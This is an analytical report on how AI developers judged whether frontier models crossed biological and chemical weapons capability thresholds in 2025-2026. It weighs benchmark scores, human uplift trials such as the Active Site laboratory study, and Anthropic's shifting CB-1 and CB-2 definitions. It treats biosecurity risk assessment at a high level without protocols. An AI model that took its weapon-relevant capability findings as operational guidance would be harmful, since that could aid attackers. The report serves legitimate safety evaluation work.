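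Google DeepMind's entries also show that a model can have extra protections without a designation. Google DeepMind kept its CBRN protections on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, although the model had not reached the alert threshold. By November, the company had concluded that Deep Think was below the critical level.

### What can be compared between companies

Designations are most comparable when one company applies the same threshold and tests to successive models. There is no common scale for ranking "ASL-3", "High" and "alert threshold", which are different companies' terms. They refer to different amounts of help measured against different baselines, and they trigger different protections.

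Even scores on the same test can mislead, because developers use different versions of it. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent on an easier version of SecureBio's virology questions, in which each question has one correct answer. It tested GPT-5 on the harder version that Anthropic used, where the human baseline is 22.1% rather than 40%. Google DeepMind was still using the single-answer version for Deep Think in August 2025.

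The best comparison comes from SecureBio, which ran several companies' models on its own tests. OpenAI published these results in the GPT-5 card:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 thinking | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 44.8% | 46.0% | 45.8% | Not given |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 58.3% | 53.7% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% | 48.0% | 51.7% | 32.4% |
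| World-Class Biology | 44.1% | 47.6% | 37.4% | Not given |
| Average of the four | 49.1% | 48.8% | 46.6% | – |
| Designation | Below High | High | None comparable | – |

The three models' average scores are within three percentage points of one another, yet OpenAI treated one as High and kept another below High, and the third had no comparable designation. Grok 4 was clearly weaker only on World-Class Biology. These tests measure how well a model answers questions, so similar scores don't mean the three would be equally useful to an attacker. Small gaps also mean little, because two versions of one model can differ more than two companies' models do. The helpful-only version of GPT-5 scored 42.9% on the human pathogen test, almost 11 points below the ordinary version.

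Outsiders therefore need to know why a model has no designation. When Anthropic ruled out ASL-3 for Haiku 4.5, it named the tests it had relied on, so readers can judge whether those tests were good enough. If a developer says nothing, readers have to guess whether it tested the model at all.

The lack of a designation is weaker evidence that a model is safe when outsiders don't know whether its developer ever makes designations. Suppose, using the invented figures from the earlier example, that a model has a 10% chance of being above the threshold, and that its developer would designate 95% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. If this developer makes no designation, the chance falls to about 1%. If the developer never designates models, the chance stays at 10%. An outsider who thinks the two kinds of developer are equally likely should lower the estimate only to about 7%.

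## Did trials with human participants find the suspected uplift?

The trials before the 2025 designations found no significant effect. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biology experts and 50 students on written tasks about creating biological threats, giving half of them GPT-4 and the internet and the other half the internet alone. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams play attackers planning a biological attack. RAND, which published the study, said the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk".

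Models were far better at biology by 2025. In trials of that generation of models, novices with AI did much better than novices without it on computer-based biology tasks, but they gained little, if anything, in the largest laboratory trial.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological subject. It randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

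The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Staff told them what to achieve but not how to do it or which materials to use. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

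The AI group could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 became available near the end. The trial therefore tested Opus 4, one of the two models that started the 2025 designations, but the other, ChatGPT Agent, is not on the published list. All the models ran without safety classifiers.

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three "core" tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI did so, compared with five without it.

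| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

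The last column gives the probability of a result at least this favorable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when this probability is below 0.05, and none of the probabilities here are.

Cell culture came closest to a significant difference in success rates. The difference becomes significant (80% with AI against 63% without, P = 0.025) if the analysis leaves out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. This is weak evidence because the researchers made several such comparisons without correcting for the chance that one would be significant by luck. They also used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI, and a two-sided test would give a P of about 0.05. In their discussion, they nevertheless claim that AI "did improve cell culture performance". That is too strong for the success rate but fairer for speed, since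 people with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average, with an interval of one to 11 days.

Few people finished the harder tasks, so the researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% chance of any benefit. For completing all three core tasks, the estimated ratio was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

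People with AI also got further through the tasks. More people in the AI group succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the steps are not independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a small early lead can reappear at many later steps. AI probably helped novices get started and make progress, without clearly helping more of them finish.

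### What the trial could have missed

The trial was large for its kind but too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which proved too high. Parry and colleagues asked 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. Their median forecasts were also too high, at 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

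Only about 6% of participants completed the core tasks, so one or two people could change the result. If two more people in the AI group had completed them, that group would have come out ahead, with 7.8%. The researchers calculated that the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a model that tripled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds, which would raise the rate to about 12%. Active Site would have needed roughly 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

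The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. This still rules out the gain of about 15 points that forecasters had expected and the gain of about 22 that the researchers had planned for. It does not rule out a gain of five points, which would nearly double the completion rate.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of the trial, draws much the same conclusion. It expresses "some confidence" that the models did not have a large effect, and notes that measuring the effect precisely would require a larger sample.

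### Larger gains on the computer

The same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect. The study, by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, used eight sets of biology tasks and involved no laboratory work. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks, usually only one each.

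| Test | Internet only | With AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Not given | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| One task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not given |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not given |

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets, and they beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. The comparison with experts was not quite fair, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

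The exception was the long virology task, where AI did not improve participants' performance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help. The result is therefore hard to interpret, but it fits with AI helping less when people already have the right source.

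The study's headline figure is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This is an odds ratio, and it overstates the increase in accuracy itself, which rose from about 5% to just over 17%. An odds ratio (OR) converts into an ordinary ratio of success rates through

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{OR}}{1-p_0+p_0\times\text{OR}}$$

where $p_0$ is the success rate without AI. With $p_0$ at 5%, the accuracy ratio is about 3.6, with an interval of about 2.4 to 5.3. That excludes a small benefit on these tests as firmly as the Active Site trial excludes a very large one in the laboratory. On this common scale, the interval overlaps only slightly with Active Site's pooled interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

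The evidence for the large effect has some weaknesses. Most of the question-and-answer results come from the same ten people, some participants had experience testing or prompting language models, and a few found questions from two of the public tests online. These problems seem unlikely to explain a fourfold or fivefold difference on SecureBio's virology questions, but they make the figure a poor guide to what an ordinary novice would gain.

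The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar result. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible virology laboratory protocol compared with people who used only the internet. The institute scored the protocols with a rubric and checked the feasibility of selected ones in a laboratory. The laboratory checks make the scores more credible, but they do not show that the non-experts could have carried out the protocols.

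Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's finding, from internal studies, that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model. This is consistent with the Active Site trial, where some novices succeeded both with and without AI. The institute may have evidence of uplift too, but to show it, the institute would have to publish how a comparison group did.

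### Small pilots and tacit knowledge

Two earlier laboratory trials were too small to be conclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a harmless three-day task with bacteria. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. Five could use OpenAI's o1, an older model than those in the Active Site trial, and five had only the internet.

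On the first attempt, three people with o1 finished, compared with one without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. A chemical test confirmed the intended product for three people with o1 and two without. Even the gap on the first attempt would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if o1 had no effect. Staff also gave hints to people who were stuck, which probably narrowed the difference.

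Anthropic ran an even smaller pilot in 2024, with eight people and basic laboratory protocols. The company found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many had suggested. It then helped sponsor the Active Site trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

The larger trial partly supports Anthropic's view. Cell culture depends heavily on tacit knowledge, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet 55% of the participants with only the internet managed it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. AI has less to add if novices can already learn a skill from free videos.

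Molecular cloning was much harder for the participants. Besides the manual work, they had to analyze DNA sequences and choose the right fragments and chemicals. The models often got this wrong, even though it looks like the kind of problem a language model should help with. The usual assumption that AI supplies the knowledge and novices lack only manual skill therefore does not describe this trial very well.

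The pilots and the larger trial also show how hard it is to choose a task. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend one that almost nobody can finish without AI, because an easy task leaves little room for improvement. In cell culture, 55% of participants succeeded using only the internet, so even a perfect AI group would have produced a ratio of only 1.8. The core tasks were too hard, since hardly anyone finished them even with AI. A trial needs a task that is nearly impossible without AI but feasible with it, and researchers can find out whether such a task exists only by running the trial.

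### Why did the results differ so much?

The obvious difference is that laboratory work is physical. A correct answer earns full marks on a test, but in a laboratory the person still has to carry it out, often over several days, and may have to start over if a sample is contaminated.

The tests also supplied questions that experts had written in technical language, with the relevant details included. Active Site's participants had to notice that something had gone wrong, work out which details mattered and describe them to a model. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph would often have been the easiest way to show a model the problem. However, the researchers found no sign that people who uploaded more images or used AI more heavily did better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

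Novices also had trouble recognizing bad advice. In the cloning task, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones. In Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tests, participants with AI were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident in an answer. On several tests, the best models did better alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that people sometimes rejected good answers or accepted bad ones. Such mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because one wrong answer can waste a week of work.

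Romero-Severson and colleagues found a more basic kind of error while designing their pilot. An earlier version of the study used a ChatGPT model that could see and speak, and the model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1, although users then complained that its answers were too long.

The difficulty of the core tasks is the main reason the Active Site interval is so wide, but it would not by itself make AI look useless. Requiring success at several tasks should magnify an advantage from AI. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely at each of three independent tasks, it would make success at all three about 2.9 times as likely. In the researchers' model, success at the core tasks was only 1.32 times as likely with AI, presumably because AI brought no visible benefit in cloning and because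 the same able people tended to succeed at several tasks.

### How far does the laboratory result count against the designations?

The Active Site trial is the best public evidence on whether the models of mid-2025 helped novices do laboratory work, and it makes it less likely that they helped a great deal. If a dangerous model would triple a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, the trial had about a 27% chance of missing that effect. It would almost always find no significant gain from a model that did not help, so its null result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.28. In the earlier invented example, a model with a high score on a rule-out test had a 21% chance of being dangerous. The trial's result would lower that chance to about 7%, or to about 15% if a dangerous model only doubled the odds.

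Which of these figures is more relevant depends on how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful", and neither company has said. Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for acceptable uplift offers a rough comparison, since the company first derived it for a real-world trial. The pooled interval's upper end is 2.62, just below that limit and just above 2.53, the uplift that Anthropic measured when people planned with Opus 4. AI could therefore have helped as much in the laboratory as it did with planning, though the best estimate is much lower.

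Participants could switch freely among the models, and Claude models produced only about a quarter of the text. The trial measured what people gained from a mixture of products, so it can't rule out uplift from Opus 4 in particular. It is even weaker evidence about ChatGPT Agent, whose main advantage was in searching and combining many sources.

The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks, so even the nine people who completed all three core tasks had not shown they could run a whole project. These simplifications strengthen the case that a typical novice could not have built a weapon with the models of the time.

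Other features could make the trial understate the danger. Participants had about 156 hours and could not study outside the sessions or ask another person for help. A determined attacker could take a year, the period Anthropic's threshold allows, or recruit someone with experience. The trial measured the average effect on ordinary volunteers, but a single unusually able and persistent person might be enough for an attack. The researchers found no group that benefited more than others, but they could check this only for cell culture, and a trial of this size would miss a rare type of person.

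Skilled people may also gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognize mistakes. GPT-4 helped experts more than students in OpenAI's 2024 study, although neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's trial of experts with Opus 4 was a written exercise, so it can't show what they would have gained in a laboratory.

The people who had forecast the results changed their risk estimates only a little. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of this size seems about right for a surprising result on one part of the problem.

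Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site study, had earlier proposed a "gold standard" trial, which the study partly realized. In a post for METR (2026), he wrote that the result suggests the current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. He still thinks companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because safeguards take months to develop and they improve with use. Anthropic gave a similar reason for preparing early.

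Neither company could have waited for this trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way, and the results appeared nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. The results make it less likely that the model was as dangerous as Anthropic feared, but they do not show that the precaution was a mistake given the evidence available in May 2025.

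METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster automated tests. Active Site has committed to repeating its study as models improve. Newer models could do better, and so could people with more practice using them. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If they are right, another trial of 153 people would probably again find no significant difference.

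## Did the developers later confirm, revise or withdraw their judgements?

As of February 2026, Anthropic had neither cleared Claude Opus 4 nor found it dangerous. In May 2025, the company said it might return the model to ASL-2 protections if further testing cleared it. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors posed.

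Anthropic had meanwhile extended the precaution to every new model whose general capabilities were similar to or greater than Opus 4's. By June 2026, its best model was close to the next biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons, and this raised much the same question.

### Why Opus 4 never got a verdict

Anthropic explained that it did not know how skilled an attacker would be, that experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, and that its tests used stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. A good laboratory trial could help show how much tacit knowledge matters. More tests like those Anthropic ran in 2025 would not have solved any of the three problems.

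Anthropic also stopped running the planning trial, the test that came closest to an answer. In February, it wrote that it reserved such expensive trials for models below the frontier, where the choice between ASL-2 and ASL-3 is still open. Stronger models get ASL-3 protections anyway. The February report therefore has no planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, and gives the 2.53 uplift from Opus 4 instead. This saves money without weakening the protections, but it leaves no newer result to compare with Opus 4's. Anthropic kept running other uplift trials with its best models, but designed them mainly to test for help with novel weapons.

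The report now labels a 2.8-fold uplift the "ASL-3 threshold" and omits the fivefold threshold. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8-fold, but Anthropic still did not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections.

The report also gives a score for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had described as "well below" the ASL-3 thresholds when releasing it under ASL-2. The model scored 0.76 on the first long virology task, close to the task's threshold of 0.8. Anthropic's description may be accurate for the evidence as a whole, but not for this test.

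Anthropic had little practical reason to decide whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, because the protections were already running and newer models would have needed them even if Opus 4 did not. The company acknowledged in its later system cards that whether a model has crossed the threshold matters less once protections are in place. That is true for a company choosing safeguards, but outsiders who want to know what the models can do still have no answer.

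### The "zone of ambiguity"

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with a third version. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not a strong argument that the risk was high either.

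Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, and called the results ambiguous. If it meant the trial by Active Site, that description somewhat understates the findings, which made a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 unlikely. Anthropic added that such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish, which is hard to dispute.

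Anthropic also acknowledged in the announcement that the 2025 designation had achieved little as a signal to others. It had hoped to use evidence that a model had reached a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act. But the designation was only a precaution, and Anthropic conceded that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for joint action. A company can protect its own models because it cannot rule out a danger, but that argument is much less likely to persuade a competitor or a legislature.

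The third version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies do not. The policy still uses "ASL-3" for the company's current protections, but no longer defines future levels as lists of required controls. The standard for future models is instead a strong argument that the risk is contained.

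### Is "treat as having" a finding?

The new policy also replaced CBRN-3 with a threshold that Anthropic's system cards call CB-1. CB-1 keeps most of the main definition from 2025, but it leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and covers only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The new policy also dropped the looser definition in the old appendix, under which help at a single stage was enough.

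Anthropic's statements about CB-1 in 2026 are all hedged:

| Model | Date (2026) | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Models under ASL-3, including Opus 4.6 | February | "potentially do meet" the threshold |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | "treat Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities" |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | More capable than models "conservatively treated as having CB-1 capabilities" |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | More capable than models "conservatively treated as having CB-1 capabilities" |

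"Treat as having" is therefore still a precaution. In the cards for all three later models, Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold. For Mythos 5, it said it would assign CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", because the model was stronger than earlier models for which it had not ruled out CB-1.

This default differs from the one in 2025. Opus 4 got its designation after Anthropic had tested it and failed to make a case for its safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the same treatment because it was at least comparable to Opus 4, and Opus 5 got it because it was more capable than Sonnet 4.6. The reasoning is sound if the first judgement was, but each step adds almost no new evidence about danger. The later judgements therefore rest almost entirely on the virology scores, the opinions of Deloitte's experts and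 a trial in which about nine people used Opus 4.

Anthropic had better evidence for Mythos 5 than for Opus 4. Its assessments were consistent with the model giving specific, actionable information that could save even experts substantial time. However, CB-1 is about people with basic training, and most of the new evidence came from people with doctorates. A model that saves an expert weeks of work may still leave a novice unable to complete the laboratory work, as most participants in the Active Site trial were.

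The automated tests no longer help much. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the first long virology task, below the 0.83 that Anthropic reported for Opus 4 a year earlier, although Anthropic considered Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained. Anthropic attributes the lower score to Mythos 5 writing shorter answers and skipping small steps that the scoring rewards. This is plausible, and it means the test now partly measures how much detail a model writes down. Anthropic has also renamed its cutoffs, so a score of 0.8, which used to point to ASL-3, is now a "benchmark of notable capability".

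Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk from known weapons. In February, it rated its models' contribution to that risk "very low but not negligible". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company published its second Risk Report, covering the period to 15 July, on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, says Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The revision is evidence about how well the protections worked, not about how dangerous the models would be without them.

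### The same question one level up

The next threshold, CB-2, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 was below the equivalent threshold at the time, partly because all its models scored below the rule-out line on four of six computational biology tasks. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored above that line on all six tasks and above the upper line on three. It also scored 0.603 on SecureBio's questions about creative biological engineering, compared with 0.45 for Opus 4 and 0.14 for people with PhDs.

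Within nine months, these tests had therefore stopped ruling out the higher danger, just as earlier tests had stopped ruling out the lower one. Anthropic turned to exercises with experts. In one, people with PhDs tried to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task with the model's help. Anthropic would consider the danger ruled out if they made at least 1.8 critical failures on average. According to the February report, they averaged 5.6, about three times the threshold, so this test still provided some reassurance. Experts using Opus 4 had averaged more, 8.36, in a similar exercise, but the two results may not be strictly comparable.

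Experts who questioned Opus 4.6 called it a "force multiplier" for the speed and breadth of research. They also found that it invented citations, was overconfident and struggled to tell good ideas from implausible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet give either well-resourced groups or novices substantial help with novel weapons.

The report rates the risk from novel weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty, which is higher than its rating for known weapons because the safeguards differ. Anthropic relied on classifiers to block help with known weapons, but for novel weapons it relied almost entirely on its models not being capable enough to help. It worried that wider blocking would obstruct useful research in the life sciences.

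### Claude Mythos 5 near the border

That reliance on limited ability became much harder to justify in June, when Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic judged that the underlying model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models and placed it "near the border".

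The strongest evidence that the model might have crossed the threshold came from a harmless planning exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant diseases, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outscored all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the teams would have worked about 36 times faster with AI.

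Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But the result comes from only six teams, and if the two groups were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The exercise also had no teams without the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would otherwise have been. The figure of 72.5 days is the graders' guess.

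Two other exercises concerned weapons more directly. Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, planned a biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In the chemical weapons exercise, seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet. The uplift was mostly moderate, and the plans still faced physical and scaling problems that the model could not solve.

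In the 2026 biological exercise, "uplift" meant the teams' own impression of how much the model had helped, whereas Anthropic's 2025 trial measured it as a ratio of scores. Such impressions are useful but easier to inflate. The chemical exercise had a control group of three, which is too small to give a reliable baseline.

Anthropic cited two main weaknesses as evidence against CB-2. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered truly new, and it showed poor strategic judgment, sometimes carrying out a plan after noticing a flaw in it. Anthropic also discounted the model's impressive test scores because AI tends to do worse in real settings than on well-defined tasks.

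For known weapons, Anthropic treated its models as dangerous because it could not tell how test results translated into real help. For novel weapons, however, it took the same doubt as a reason to think that the model fell short. Both conclusions can be right, since CB-2 is a much more demanding threshold, but the company required stronger evidence to declare that a model had reached CB-2 than to treat one as CB-1.

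### A threshold that had just changed

Anthropic rewrote the definition of CB-2 on 26 May, two weeks before it released Mythos 5. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which contains the current definition, the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". A model must now be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Its help would have to let a well-funded team with recent PhDs go from design to deployment without the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, that the team would otherwise have needed.

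| Date | The ability in question | Anthropic's June description of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Substantially uplifting moderately resourced state weapons programs | Can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" |
| February 2026 | Substantial uplift to well-resourced actors making novel weapons | Can likely speed up expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success" |
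| May 2026 | Replacing scarce world-leading specialists from start to finish | Falls short, but replacement "may now be possible in a few areas" |

Mythos 5 would probably have counted as dangerous under either of the earlier standards, or at least Anthropic could not have ruled that out. But the revision also made the threshold easier to reach in one respect, because the new definition includes weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19, while the February report concerned far more damaging ones. Substitution may also be a better test than "substantial" help, which nobody had defined. Still, Anthropic should expect questions about the timing, since it redefined the threshold two weeks before finding that its new model was close to it.

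The standard of proof had also changed. Anthropic's 2025 policy required an affirmative case that a model near the threshold had not crossed it. Anthropic probably could not have made that case for Mythos 5, and would have had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, as it did with Opus 4.

In practice, Anthropic did take much of the precaution. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biological research, and the product switches to a weaker Claude model when they detect such a request. The classifiers do roughly what the policy calls for with CB-2 models, which is to extend protections like ASL-3 to more uses of the model. Anthropic had also added protections in 2025, but it announced then that it was acting as if the model had crossed the threshold, whereas in 2026 it announced that Fable 5 had not.

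The official classifications alone therefore understate Anthropic's concern about Mythos 5. The difference also matters for security, because the policy recommends that a developer with a CB-2 model be able to withstand well-resourced attackers, roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level alone, and it kept its ASL-3 security for Mythos 5. It acknowledged that a determined and sophisticated state "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing it, but did not think such states were currently prioritizing this.

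An intermediate level between CB-1 and CB-2 would describe this situation better than "not crossed". Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already work this way. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier and more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for AI that automates research, but it includes none for novel weapons. But each new level would need its own definition and tests, and the existing levels have been hard to define.

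The new restrictions soon proved too broad. Anthropic had warned that it had favored coverage over precision to launch Fable 5 sooner. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic still barred work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. The change corrected the safeguards and does not show that Anthropic had become less worried about the model.

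### Opus 5 and the problem of ranking models

In July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 without running any new biological or chemical exercises with people. Its reason was that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. The automated scores do not clearly support this:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 | 0.77 | 0.802 |
| Virology task 2 | 0.91 | 0.872 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.56 | 0.59 |
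| Synthesis screening, targets with a viable design | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Opus 5 also performed about as well as Mythos 5, or slightly better, on two further tests of biological sequence design that Anthropic ran with the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 5 was less capable in this area, partly because of a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 harmless proteins by itself. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in another, where it produced no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic attributed this to Opus 5 spending too long checking its own work.

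That may well be a real weakness, but three runs are not many. The experiment also tested the models alone, while CB-2 is about what a team of experts could do with a model. An expert would presumably notice that the model had stopped producing anything and tell it to move on.

Because of this ranking, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of biological protections as the older Claude Opus 4.8, without the wider restrictions on Fable 5. It thus treated two models with similar test scores differently, as OpenAI had done with o3 and ChatGPT Agent a year earlier. Anthropic, however, explained its reason and described the experiment.

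### How firm was the decision on Mythos 5.1?

Anthropic sounded more certain about Mythos 5.1 in September than it had about Mythos 5 in June. It wrote that it had "determined" that the newer model did not cross CB-2, although it found modest improvements over Mythos 5 and Opus 5. It still kept the wider biology restrictions in place.

The crop exercise went differently this time. Two specialist teams and three generalist teams took part, and the specialists came out slightly ahead. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' submissions from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. Anthropic agreed with the firm that ran the exercise that generalists largely overcome the gap in expertise, but that specialists keep a modest edge because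 they notice small technical problems.

The gap between specialists and generalists was small or absent in both exercises, and with so few teams, the order could easily change from one round to the next. This result therefore hardly reverses the one from June, and Anthropic had little reason to be more confident after the exercise than before.

The expert ratings were a better reason. Reviewers scored the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median score was 2, and those who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or worse than Mythos 5. No expert has yet given a model a 4, the score that corresponds most closely to CB-2.

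Only three chemists' ratings are described. Two considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. With this much disagreement, three ratings are too few to show much about the model's ability. Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to try to design a new agent using the model. The model contributed substantially, but the plans were only marginally feasible, and the fellows had to rely on their own expertise to get useful answers.

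The automated results may understate what the model can do. In one of the Dyno tests, models had two hours of computing and a million tokens (the units in which they read and write text), while the human participants had two to three hours. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a full day, two million tokens and graded reports of earlier attempts, its results improved on almost every measure. The reports may explain much of the improvement, but a serious weapons program would also have more than two hours and could learn from its failures.

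These decisions depend heavily on the opinions of a few people, so independent review would be valuable. Anthropic's policy provides for outside experts to read an almost unredacted Risk Report and publish their disagreements, with a target of 30 days for their comments. In February, the company wrote that its models did not yet require such a review, though it was running pilots. The policy defines "highly capable" models, which concern Anthropic most, by their ability to automate research, not by their knowledge of biology. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request a review even when the policy does not require one.

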